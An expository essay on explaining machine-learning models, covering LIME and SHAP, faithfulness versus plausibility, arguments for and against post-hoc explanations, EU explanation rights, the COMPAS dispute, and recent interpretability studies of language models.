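# Explaining machine-learning models: when an explanation is evidence and when it only persuades

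## What it means to explain a fitted model

A fitted model is a function that turns inputs into predictions, using settings a computer has learned from data. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many of the most accurate models combine so many settings that nobody can follow a prediction by reading them. The field that tries to make these predictions understandable is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. Some researchers in it build readable models, such as a short list of rules or a small sum of terms, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly. Others run a separate tool on a model after training, without changing it, to produce a post-hoc explanation. Researchers disagree about how much such an explanation is worth as evidence, and about what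 it could be evidence of.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants using records of past borrowers. The records show each borrower's debt ratio (the share of available credit in use), number of late payments, account age, and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a function that predicts repayment from the other columns with as little error as possible, and the bank runs that function on each new applicant. The function might be a scorecard that subtracts set numbers of points for late payments and a high debt ratio. A loan officer can redo that arithmetic by hand, so the scorecard is a readable model. Or the function might be the combined vote of a thousand decision trees. No officer can trace that vote, so one who has to give an applicant a reason for a refusal will probably use a tool. The popular tools return an attribution, a list that gives each input a share of the credit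 or blame for one prediction. For example, an attribution might count 5 points against the applicant for late payments and 5 for the debt ratio.

Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-score company FICO trains its models with logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) and gives interpretability as a reason. But a model with a simple form can still be hard to read. Under the strictest test Lipton considers, a person given the inputs and the model's settings should be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A weighted sum of several thousand inputs fails that test, as does a very deep decision tree, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than either.

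### Who asks, and for what

Researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the term, and Lipton argues that it stands for several distinct demands. These demands all arise when the usual evaluation, which compares a model's predictions with known outcomes, leaves out something people care about. A hiring model, for instance, should satisfy ethics and law as well as predict productivity, but nobody knows how to include ethics and law in the evaluation.

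In the loan case, the bank's managers want to trust the model. If trust means confidence in its accuracy, they can get that from a test on held-back records, and an explanation adds nothing. Trust can also mean being comfortable with handing decisions over, which depends on which applicants the model gets wrong. The bank loses little by handing decisions to a model that errs only where a human officer would also err, but a model with the same overall accuracy that fails on easy cases needs a person watching it.

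The bank's engineers have a narrower interest in finding faults that the accuracy figure hides, such as an input that happens to predict the outcome in the records but will not do so in use. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of the held-back messages right. Their explanation tool, LIME, then showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. No one would expect that pattern to hold elsewhere. A rough explanation can still be useful for this purpose, because the engineer can check the suspicion afterwards by other means.

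A refused applicant who wants to contest the decision needs the truth about the model, including any mistakes it makes about people. Lipton infers that a useful explanation must give this applicant reasons that could turn out to be false, and a way to get the decision changed if they are. An economist who studies default wants to learn why borrowers fail to repay, not how this bank's software works. A manager who only wants reassurance may accept anything that sounds reasonable, and Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy that kind of demand can produce misleading ones, deliberately or not.

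In the European Union the applicant's demand for an explanation has legal force. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In the leading case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the EU said in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on case C-203/22, that the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. A firm that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs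 the firm's interests against the person's. The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by a decision based on a "high-risk" system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* contains no exception for Article 86. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses that, as the law firm COBALT notes, include credit assessment. A 2025 working paper of the Council of the EU, written before the amendment passed, states that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so the new right seems to cover few decisions for now. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already grant an explanation. *Consumers' right to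 explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, therefore treats the GDPR as prevailing where both could apply. A loan applicant in late 2026 would thus rely on the GDPR, although Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a draft law that would amend it.

### From explanation to model, and from model to world

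Suppose the bank's tool reports that a high debt ratio lowered an applicant's score by 5 points. Someone who relies on that report may infer a claim about the model, which describes how inputs affect predictions. Here the claim is that the debt ratio lowers this score by about 5 points. They may also infer from the model a claim about the world, which describes how the same quantities affect real outcomes. Here that claim is that people with high debt ratios are less likely to repay, perhaps because of the debt. When someone describes an explanation as evidence about "the underlying system", the phrase can mean the fitted model or the data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produced the loan records.

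It is easy to mistake an explanation of a model for an explanation of the process it models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the attribution method SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) open by saying that a correct interpretation of a model's output creates appropriate trust, suggests how to improve the model, and "supports understanding of the process being modeled". The first two benefits need only a correct account of the model. The third also needs the model to be right about the process, which their method does not test.

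A claim about how a model works can be true even when the corresponding claim about the world is false. Lipton observes that a borrower can improve their debt ratio, and so their credit score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. The borrower's ability to repay has not changed, so it would be wrong to conclude that the lower ratio made them a safer borrower. Lipton also describes a model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Both versions may be easy to read, but a reader who took the sign of that weight as a finding about vaccines would reach opposite conclusions depending on which inputs the analyst chose.

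Claims about a model and claims about the world need different checks. The bank can change an input to its model, run it again and see how the score changes, as many times as it likes. To learn how debt affects repayment, it needs an experiment on borrowers, or data and assumptions strong enough to rule out hidden causes of both. Other models may also predict about as well from the same records while using the debt ratio differently (such a collection of models is called a Rashomon set), which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about the world from any single model.

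A readable model shortens the first step because the reader can inspect the scorecard without a tool, but it doesn't change the length of the second step.

### Faithful and plausible

The first step depends on the explanation being faithful, which means that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a program trained on human-written justifications to write a sentence justifying each prediction. The program learns to produce what a person would say, and nothing in its training ties the sentence to what the model did.

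Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone with power. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes describes the model's reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would at least have made the judge cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation's faithfulness cannot be tested by asking people to rate it or by measuring whether it improves their decisions. Ratings measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matches it would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg use an extreme thought experiment to show that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. A tool highlights parts of a text as the reasons for a model's answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation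 marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve even though every highlight is false as an account of the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a model's makers call it "inherently interpretable", that claim should be verified with the same tests as any other. Researchers had assumed, for example, that the attention weights inside a language network (numbers that set how strongly it draws on each word) showed which words mattered to its output, but later studies cast doubt on that.

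### How LIME and SHAP work

Two tools recur throughout the dispute. Both query the model without using its internals and return an attribution for one case at a time.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to approximate the complicated one near a single case.

1. Describe the case as a set of components that can be on or off. For a text these are its words, for an image its patches of similar pixels. For a loan applicant they might be facts such as "has a late payment".
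2. Make many variants of the case by switching off random subsets of the components, and run the model on each.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where the width σ sets how local the explanation will be.
4. Choose a small number K of components, and fit a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs so that the squared errors, multiplied by the weights from step 3, are as small as possible.

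The coefficients of that sum are the explanation, and the limit K keeps it short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two cases where the method can fail. It can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia tone isn't located in any particular patch of the image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear fit. They point out that the size of the fitting error gives some warning of this second problem, and that a tool could show it to the user.

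SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a question in game theory: how should the members of a team divide what they earned together? Here the inputs are the team, and the earnings are the gap between this applicant's score and a baseline score. Begin with no inputs revealed, so that the model's output is the baseline. Reveal the inputs one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it appears. The credit generally depends on the order, so go through every possible order and take the average. In symbols, with M inputs, the share of input i is

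φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when i is added to S, and the first is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

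Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the tool has to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output given the known inputs. They approximate it, for instance by drawing the missing values from the data as if all inputs were independent, though debt and late payments surely are not. A simpler option is to fill each gap with the value from one reference applicant. The number of sets doubles with every added input, so the tool uses only a sample of them unless there are few inputs.

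The formula's appeal rests on a theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of a baseline plus one number per input, and set three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output for the case. A missing input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. The theorem therefore shows that a given model and a way of filling the gaps yield exactly one attribution that meets these conditions, but it does not rule out different models having the same attribution.

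### One explanation, two models

Suppose two banks give applicants penalty points and refuse anyone with 5 or more. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant has a late payment and 0 if not, and let x2 be 1 if the debt ratio is high and 0 if not. The first bank penalises only the combination, giving 10·x1·x2 points. The second penalises each problem separately, giving 5·x1 + 5·x2 points.

| Late payment, high debt | 10·x1·x2 | 5·x1 + 5·x2 |
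|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 5 |
| (1,1) | 10 | 10 |

An applicant with both problems, (1,1), is compared with a baseline applicant with neither, (0,0). At the first bank, if the late payment is revealed first, the output stays at 0, so the late payment gets 0 points and the debt then gets all 10. In the other order, the debt gets 0 and the late payment gets 10, so each averages 5. At the second bank, each problem adds 5 in either order, so each again averages 5. Both banks would send the applicant the same explanation, (5,5).

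The applicant then pays off the debt and applies again. The penalty drops from 10 to 0 at the first bank, which approves the loan, but only to 5 at the second, which still refuses it. The Court of Justice of the EU suggested telling people how much a change in the data would have altered the result, and the attribution does not contain that information.

The SHAP formula divided 10 points between two causes by a stated rule, and the division is correct under that rule for both banks. But the natural reading of (5,5) is "each problem takes off 5 points", which is true of the second bank and false of the first. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a measure called fidelity that detects this difference. Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation, used as a model itself, gives the same answer as the original model. Read as a formula, (5,5) matches the second bank on all four rows of the table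 and the first bank on two.

LIME's coefficients depend on how local the user makes the fit. With a constant term and equal weight on all four rows, the coefficients for the first bank are again 5 and 5, but every fitted value misses the true one by 2.5 points. The user could take that error as a warning, since the second bank's fit is perfect. As the width σ shrinks, the distant row (0,0) loses its weight and the first bank's coefficients approach 10 and 10, because removing either of this applicant's problems eliminates the whole penalty. Those coefficients distinguish the two banks, but they depend on the width the user chose, and they add up to 20 points for a 10-point penalty. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns the Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights, which forces the fit to be exact when all components are on and when all are off. With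 those weights, the first bank's coefficients are 5 and 5 again, the same as the second bank's.

Any explanation simpler than its model will lose something in this way. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that looking for a strictly faithful explanation is looking for a "unicorn", and that papers will keep refuting methods by counterexample without helping anyone choose between them. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, and they suggest two scales. One compares models and tasks, since a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering. The other compares regions of the input space, down to single cases. The first bank could use the second scale. For each refused applicant, it could rerun its model with one problem removed, and send the attribution only if the score moved by roughly the number of points in the letter.

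## The case that approximate explanations still inform

Defenders of post-hoc explanations accept that an explanation simpler than its model will be wrong somewhere, but they deny that this makes it worthless, because scientists also explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its particles as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions make almost no difference to these quantities. As Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs*, physicists can check this by writing a more accurate equation as a long series, in which each added term comes from a more detailed picture of the particles. In those conditions, the added terms shrink towards zero. The simple law makes it easy to see which facts about the gas matter, which is hard to see from the longer equation.

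### The argument from idealisation

Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that attribution tools idealise the models they explain. In Sullivan's summary of his view, a tool like LIME simplifies the model, marks the inputs that made the difference to one decision (such as a high debt ratio), and focuses on the one causal pattern that produced that decision.

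*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adds that some falsehood is unavoidable, because an explanation that was accurate about every detail of a complex model would be as hard to follow as the model. Oh argues that the falsehood need not spoil the explanation if people know where and how it diverges from the truth, which the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig calls "awareness of departure".

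Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. People gain understanding from a scientific model that is false in some respects, provided that its errors do not affect the question they are asking and that they know where the model stops holding.
2. A post-hoc explanation is a simplified model of a fitted model, and is false in some respects.
3. Its errors do not affect the question its user is asking.
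4. Its user knows where it stops holding.
5. Therefore its user can gain understanding of the fitted model from it.

The first two premises seem safe, but whether the third holds depends on the question being asked. The first bank's attribution, 5 points for the late payment and 5 for the debt, is good enough for an applicant who asks whether both problems played a part, but it misleads one who asks what will happen after paying off the debt.

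Oh also applies the objection to readable models. A readable model simplifies the world, so anyone who accepts one despite its errors about the world should also accept an explanation despite its errors about a model. That comparison seems fair for a scientist who studies the world. It helps the refused applicant less, because a scorecard is the rule the bank applied, even though it may be wrong about borrowers.

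Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) make a more practical case in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They observe that human experts often give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgements, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would respond to changes in its input, and a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when it highlighted the influential parts of the X-ray. Wang and Yin's experiment is stronger evidence that explanations inform, because it measured what people learned about the model. An explanation that is false about the model can still improve decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation. Hatherley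 and colleagues also concede that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation.

### Do users know where the explanation fails?

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, agree that most post-hoc explanations resemble scientific models, but they think the comparison shows how much the explanations lack. They borrow from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted a model's properties into those known to match the thing modelled, those known not to match it, and those nobody has checked. Anyone relying on a model needs to know which properties belong in which group. In the first bank's attribution, the total of 10 points matches the bank's model but the separate effect of each problem does not, and an applicant who has only the letter cannot tell which is which.

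An example that Mittelstadt and colleagues take from the researcher Tim Miller shows that a small change in the input can make a list of weights inaccurate. Suppose you believe that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If you hear that it has three wings, you will probably conclude that it is a bee that lost one. If you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. No single weight on the number of wings describes both responses. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so the importance of the legs also depends on the wings.

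The limits of an explanation also depend on choices its user may never see. To measure how much part of an image matters, a tool has to replace that part with something. If the tool uses plain grey, parts that were already grey appear to have no effect. If it uses a blurred copy, the colours hardly change, so the model appears to use only fine texture and ignore colour. A user who sees only the finished picture could mistake either result for a fact about the model.

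Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that these approximations can be very useful to experts who know where they break down, and to technicians who use them only within tested limits. They consider the value to lay people "highly questionable", and say the field generally avoids testing approximations and mapping where they hold. The bank's engineer can do this testing more easily than the physicist, because rerunning a model on altered inputs takes little computation. The engineer can therefore make the fourth premise true, at least for the cases that matter most, but the applicant must rely on the bank to do this.

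Oh acknowledges that the defence provides no way to measure how much departure is acceptable, and that it relies on a single case study. That study concerns what a model can teach researchers about diabetes. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) later limited this use to suggesting hypotheses that need outside support.

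### Sullivan's test for a successful idealisation

Some idealisations fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that let deposits from roads spread only 5 km, to save computation, while deposits from farms spread much further. This attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later had to drop it. The gas law is also false, so Sullivan concludes that falsehood alone cannot be what makes an idealisation fail. Her framework, SIDEs ("separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), checks an explanation method in four phases.

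1. **Purpose.** Decide what the explanation is for in this setting. It might be for understanding the model, or for recourse, which means telling people how to get a decision reversed.
2. **Idealisation practice.** Identify the way in which the method simplifies, and justify it for that purpose. Sullivan assumes, as a working hypothesis, that explanation tools follow the minimalist practice described by the philosopher Michael Strevens. It keeps the factors that made a difference to the result and distorts only the others.
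3. **Ideals and rules.** State the values behind the practice, turn them into a rule, and test whether the method obeys it.
4. **User-facing explanation.** Check that what people receive suits the purpose, and that they understand its limits.

A method succeeds only if it passes every phase and the phases fit together.

For the third phase, Sullivan considers three rules. Here b(x) is the model's decision on case x, and e(x) is the decision the explanation gives when used as a model. The "map" rule requires b(x) = e(x) for every x. The "elimination" rule requires that a single decision stay the same when any of the inputs the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed. The "prob" rule relaxes either of these so that it need only hold with a probability above some threshold t.

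The two banks show how the first two rules differ. Suppose both banks also record account age, which neither formula uses. The attribution for an applicant with both problems is then 5 for the late payment, 5 for the debt and 0 for account age. It passes elimination at both banks because account age never affects a decision. But map in effect requires perfect fidelity, which the attribution has only at the second bank. Elimination is a test of whether the explanation found the inputs that matter, and map is a test of whether it combines them correctly. Sullivan suggests that a method may need to satisfy both.

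Sullivan argues that LIME and SHAP fail in this phase. In a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best attribution method approached only 85% agreement with the model, and LIME often scored lower. That might be enough to satisfy the probabilistic version of map, and it could suit an engineer looking for bugs. An applicant who was refused, though, may want the actual reason and not the most probable one. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination. She infers from studies in which researchers deliberately produced explanations that hid the most important input that the tools do not reliably satisfy it. Those studies are weaker evidence than a direct test, because ordinary models are not built to deceive the tool and many of their explanations might pass.

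Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the data that would have reversed the decision, fail for a different reason. Sullivan argues that the tool must choose among many possible changes, and that the best choice depends on the purpose. Sullivan is replying to defenders who say that these explanations cannot be false because the model itself supplies the answer. An applicant who wants to understand why a loan was refused needs to know which inputs mattered most, while one who wants to get the loan needs a change they can make. If the model relied mainly on race or gender, useful advice could not mention it, and anyone who mistook the advice for the reason would miss the bias.

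Recourse also depends on how the inputs affect each other in the world. Suppose the tool tells an applicant to lower their debt ratio, and they do so by opening a new credit card, which raises their available credit. The new card also lowers the average age of their accounts, so if the model uses that too, the bank may refuse them again. To foresee this, a tool needs a causal model of the inputs, but Sullivan cites a survey by Karimi and colleagues in which most methods did not aim for one. She sees more promise in a method by Karimi and colleagues that works with uncertain causal knowledge. Some developers also test whether recourse helps users understand the model, when they should test whether users could carry it out.

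Sullivan's main remedy is to use several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. This would help with the two banks, whose attributions are identical. A counterfactual tool would show that clearing either problem is enough at the first bank but that the second requires both. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once can overload people, so the approach may suit engineers better than applicants. Her verdict on the tools is also qualitative and depends on the minimalist assumption. A different practice could have different rules, although its supporters would first have to justify it.

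### Discoveries confirmed by other means

An explanation can also gain credibility by leading someone to a claim about a model that a separate check confirms. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations could become part of how people evaluate models if they were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they give two examples of success.

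The first uses a concept bottleneck, a model that learns to recognise concepts chosen by experts and bases its answer on them. An expert who spots a misjudged concept can correct it. Koh and colleagues reported that these corrections significantly improved predictions of osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. This shows that people can act on the concepts, but the designers built those concepts in during training. The result is therefore better evidence for making part of a model readable than for explaining an opaque model afterwards.

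The second, a project called Sieve, did work on an already trained language model. The task was to generate software tests without regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) into features, only a few of which are active at once. Lee and colleagues describe the intervention as promoting the features for regular expressions, but Marks writes in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the researchers used the features to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. The company with the problem had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the answers. The researchers reported that their features did better than directions found from labelled examples. Changing the features changed what the model wrote,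 which confirms that they had a causal role.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced a fault to its source with a newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model began writing in it. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", so that obvious cue was not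 necessary. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language, which is good evidence for the diagnosis.

In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description by intervening on the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, scaled the difference between them, and added it to the model's activation at that point. When the scaling was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.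 The intervention worked only about half the time.

The same researchers also studied errors in the descriptions. Some descriptions contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions, but the general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. These findings provide some of the knowledge that the fourth premise requires.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found and confirmed an explanation for a model's error without looking inside the model. Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9. An AI investigator suspected that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

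They then used thousands of such investigations to test three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and the tool from Anthropic. A separate AI agent saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and predicted whether the change would alter a particular behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate, although similar tools had helped agents uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The descriptions from Anthropic's tool almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt being changed. But they explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change altered the behaviour. Such a description may give an engineer a useful hypothesis, but the engineer still has to change the prompt to test it.

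## The case that explanations persuade and readable models should replace them

Most people who receive an explanation can't rerun the model as an engineer can, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Some critics think this affects which kinds of explanation researchers develop. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive strategies, which match the model as closely as possible, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user.

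### How approval can displace fidelity

In a descriptive strategy, a developer chooses a form for the explanation, such as a decision tree less than ten levels deep, and finds the explanation of that form that best matches the model. In a persuasive strategy, the developer accepts a worse match to give users something they want, such as brevity or a fit with what they already believe. Herman does not mean "persuasive" as an accusation, and she counts simplification among the most common persuasive treatments. Her example is a developer who fits a tree forty levels deep and then cuts off everything below the tenth.

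Her concern is that a whole field could become more persuasive without anyone noticing. The process would work like this:

1. Researchers design a method to optimise something easy to calculate, such as the length of the explanation, but then evaluate it by how well people understand or trust the result.
2. People understand and trust an explanation more readily when it fits their expectations. If they are wrong about the model, an explanation that fits their mistake can score higher than a more faithful one.
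3. Journals and conferences publish the methods with the best scores.
4. Other researchers copy those methods, including whatever made people like them, even if nobody knows what that was.

This process can happen without anyone intending to mislead. But Herman presents it as a hypothesis, and only its first step has much evidence behind it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that evaluated their method numerically, 68 scored its plausibility, the most common of the review's twelve criteria. Many such scores come from comparing an explanation with features that people marked in advance, so they measure agreement with human expectations even when no user takes part. Confirming the drift would require showing that later methods please people more and match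 their models less than the methods they replaced.

Herman suggests two remedies. One is to produce explanations in two stages, first finding the most faithful explanation in the chosen form and then adapting it to its audience, so that researchers can measure how much fidelity the second stage costs. The other is to write the user's expectations into the quantity that the method minimises, as an extra term:

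C × Σ (y_user(xᵢ) − y_expl(xᵢ))²

Here y_user(xᵢ) is the output the user expects for case i, y_expl(xᵢ) is the output the explanation gives, and C is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the user trusts their own judgement. The term explicitly rewards an explanation for agreeing with the user, and a developer can set C to 0 to see what changes. Herman acknowledges that finding out what users expect is expensive, and that any trait the formula omits will still bias the result.

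### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build readable models in areas such as criminal justice and medicine instead of explaining opaque ones.

Her first argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model in every case, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation to make its decisions. A simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the model in some cases, as defenders of such explanations accept. One that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

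This argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, but a statement about a single decision can be incomplete and still true. Rudin herself describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of hundreds of conditions holds, for example that the credit history is short and at least one past account went bad. If an applicant meets that condition, it is an exact reason for the refusal, whatever the other conditions are. The form of this model guarantees that the reason is exact, but the combined vote of a thousand decision trees would not.

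Her second argument is that an explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation tool could reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule that uses race. A defendant might then read, "This model predicts you will be arrested because you are black," even though the model never used race. Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions", because they describe how predictions vary across people without describing the calculation.

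She also criticises researchers who demonstrate image explanations only for the correct answer. In her example, a tool highlights the parts of a photograph that led a network to label it a Siberian husky. The highlighting for the label "transverse flute" on the same photograph looks essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky explanation would probably believe they had learned how the network recognises dogs.

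### COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and fitted its own model to predict who received a medium or high score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score, after controlling for age, sex, prior offences, type of charge and later arrests. The accompanying story said that this test had "isolated the effect of race".

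Rudin objects that ProPublica mistook the features of its own model for features of COMPAS. She credits this criticism to the criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, who concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself was biased.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum in which age has a single fixed weight. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no criminal record, should fall on a straight line. But the line bends for both the violence score and the general score. For the general score, it drops by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to age 50, and by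 0.021 after that. Rudin and colleagues then subtracted this age curve and trained several models to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Including race barely improved the predictions; for one type of model, the typical error fell from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

They also say that ProPublica wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship with age. That does not fit ProPublica's published table, which groups defendants as under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because the score changes with age within each group, and black defendants in these data tended to be younger. Some of the effect that ProPublica attributed to race could therefore be an effect of age. However, the reconstruction was made without any of the answers to the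 questions about work, education and drug use, which could be related to race, and the researchers admit that only Northpointe could verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an "informal description" and that practitioners did not need the technical details. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that they had taken the equation literally and that practitioners or reporters might do the same. So Northpointe's own account of its model had misled careful readers too.

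The two sides disagreed about the number of inputs. Rudin had written that COMPAS needs more than 130, and that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. In *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, equivant said that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the questions assess defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues later acknowledged that the violence score uses at most 26 of the questions. At the same error rate, about 23% of defendants would have an error in at least one of those answers, which is still a lot if nobody outside the company can recalculate the score. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who found an error in his form after a board had denied him parole, but could not show that it had changed his score.

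One of ProPublica's findings does not depend on how the COMPAS formula works. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues respond that a score based only on age would look just as unfair by this measure. Their response challenges ProPublica's interpretation of the gap but does not show that the gap is absent.

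COMPAS is only partly a test of post-hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered inputs, but ProPublica had only a fixed set of scores and could not run the formula. Rudin also notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be a readable model if Northpointe published it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against keeping models secret than against making them complex.

### Explanations from someone with opposed interests

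Northpointe had commercial reasons for giving only a partial account of its model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the provider of an explanation stands to lose from it. An engineer debugging a model and the colleague who supplies the explanation want the same thing. But a bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to provide one that is hard to challenge.

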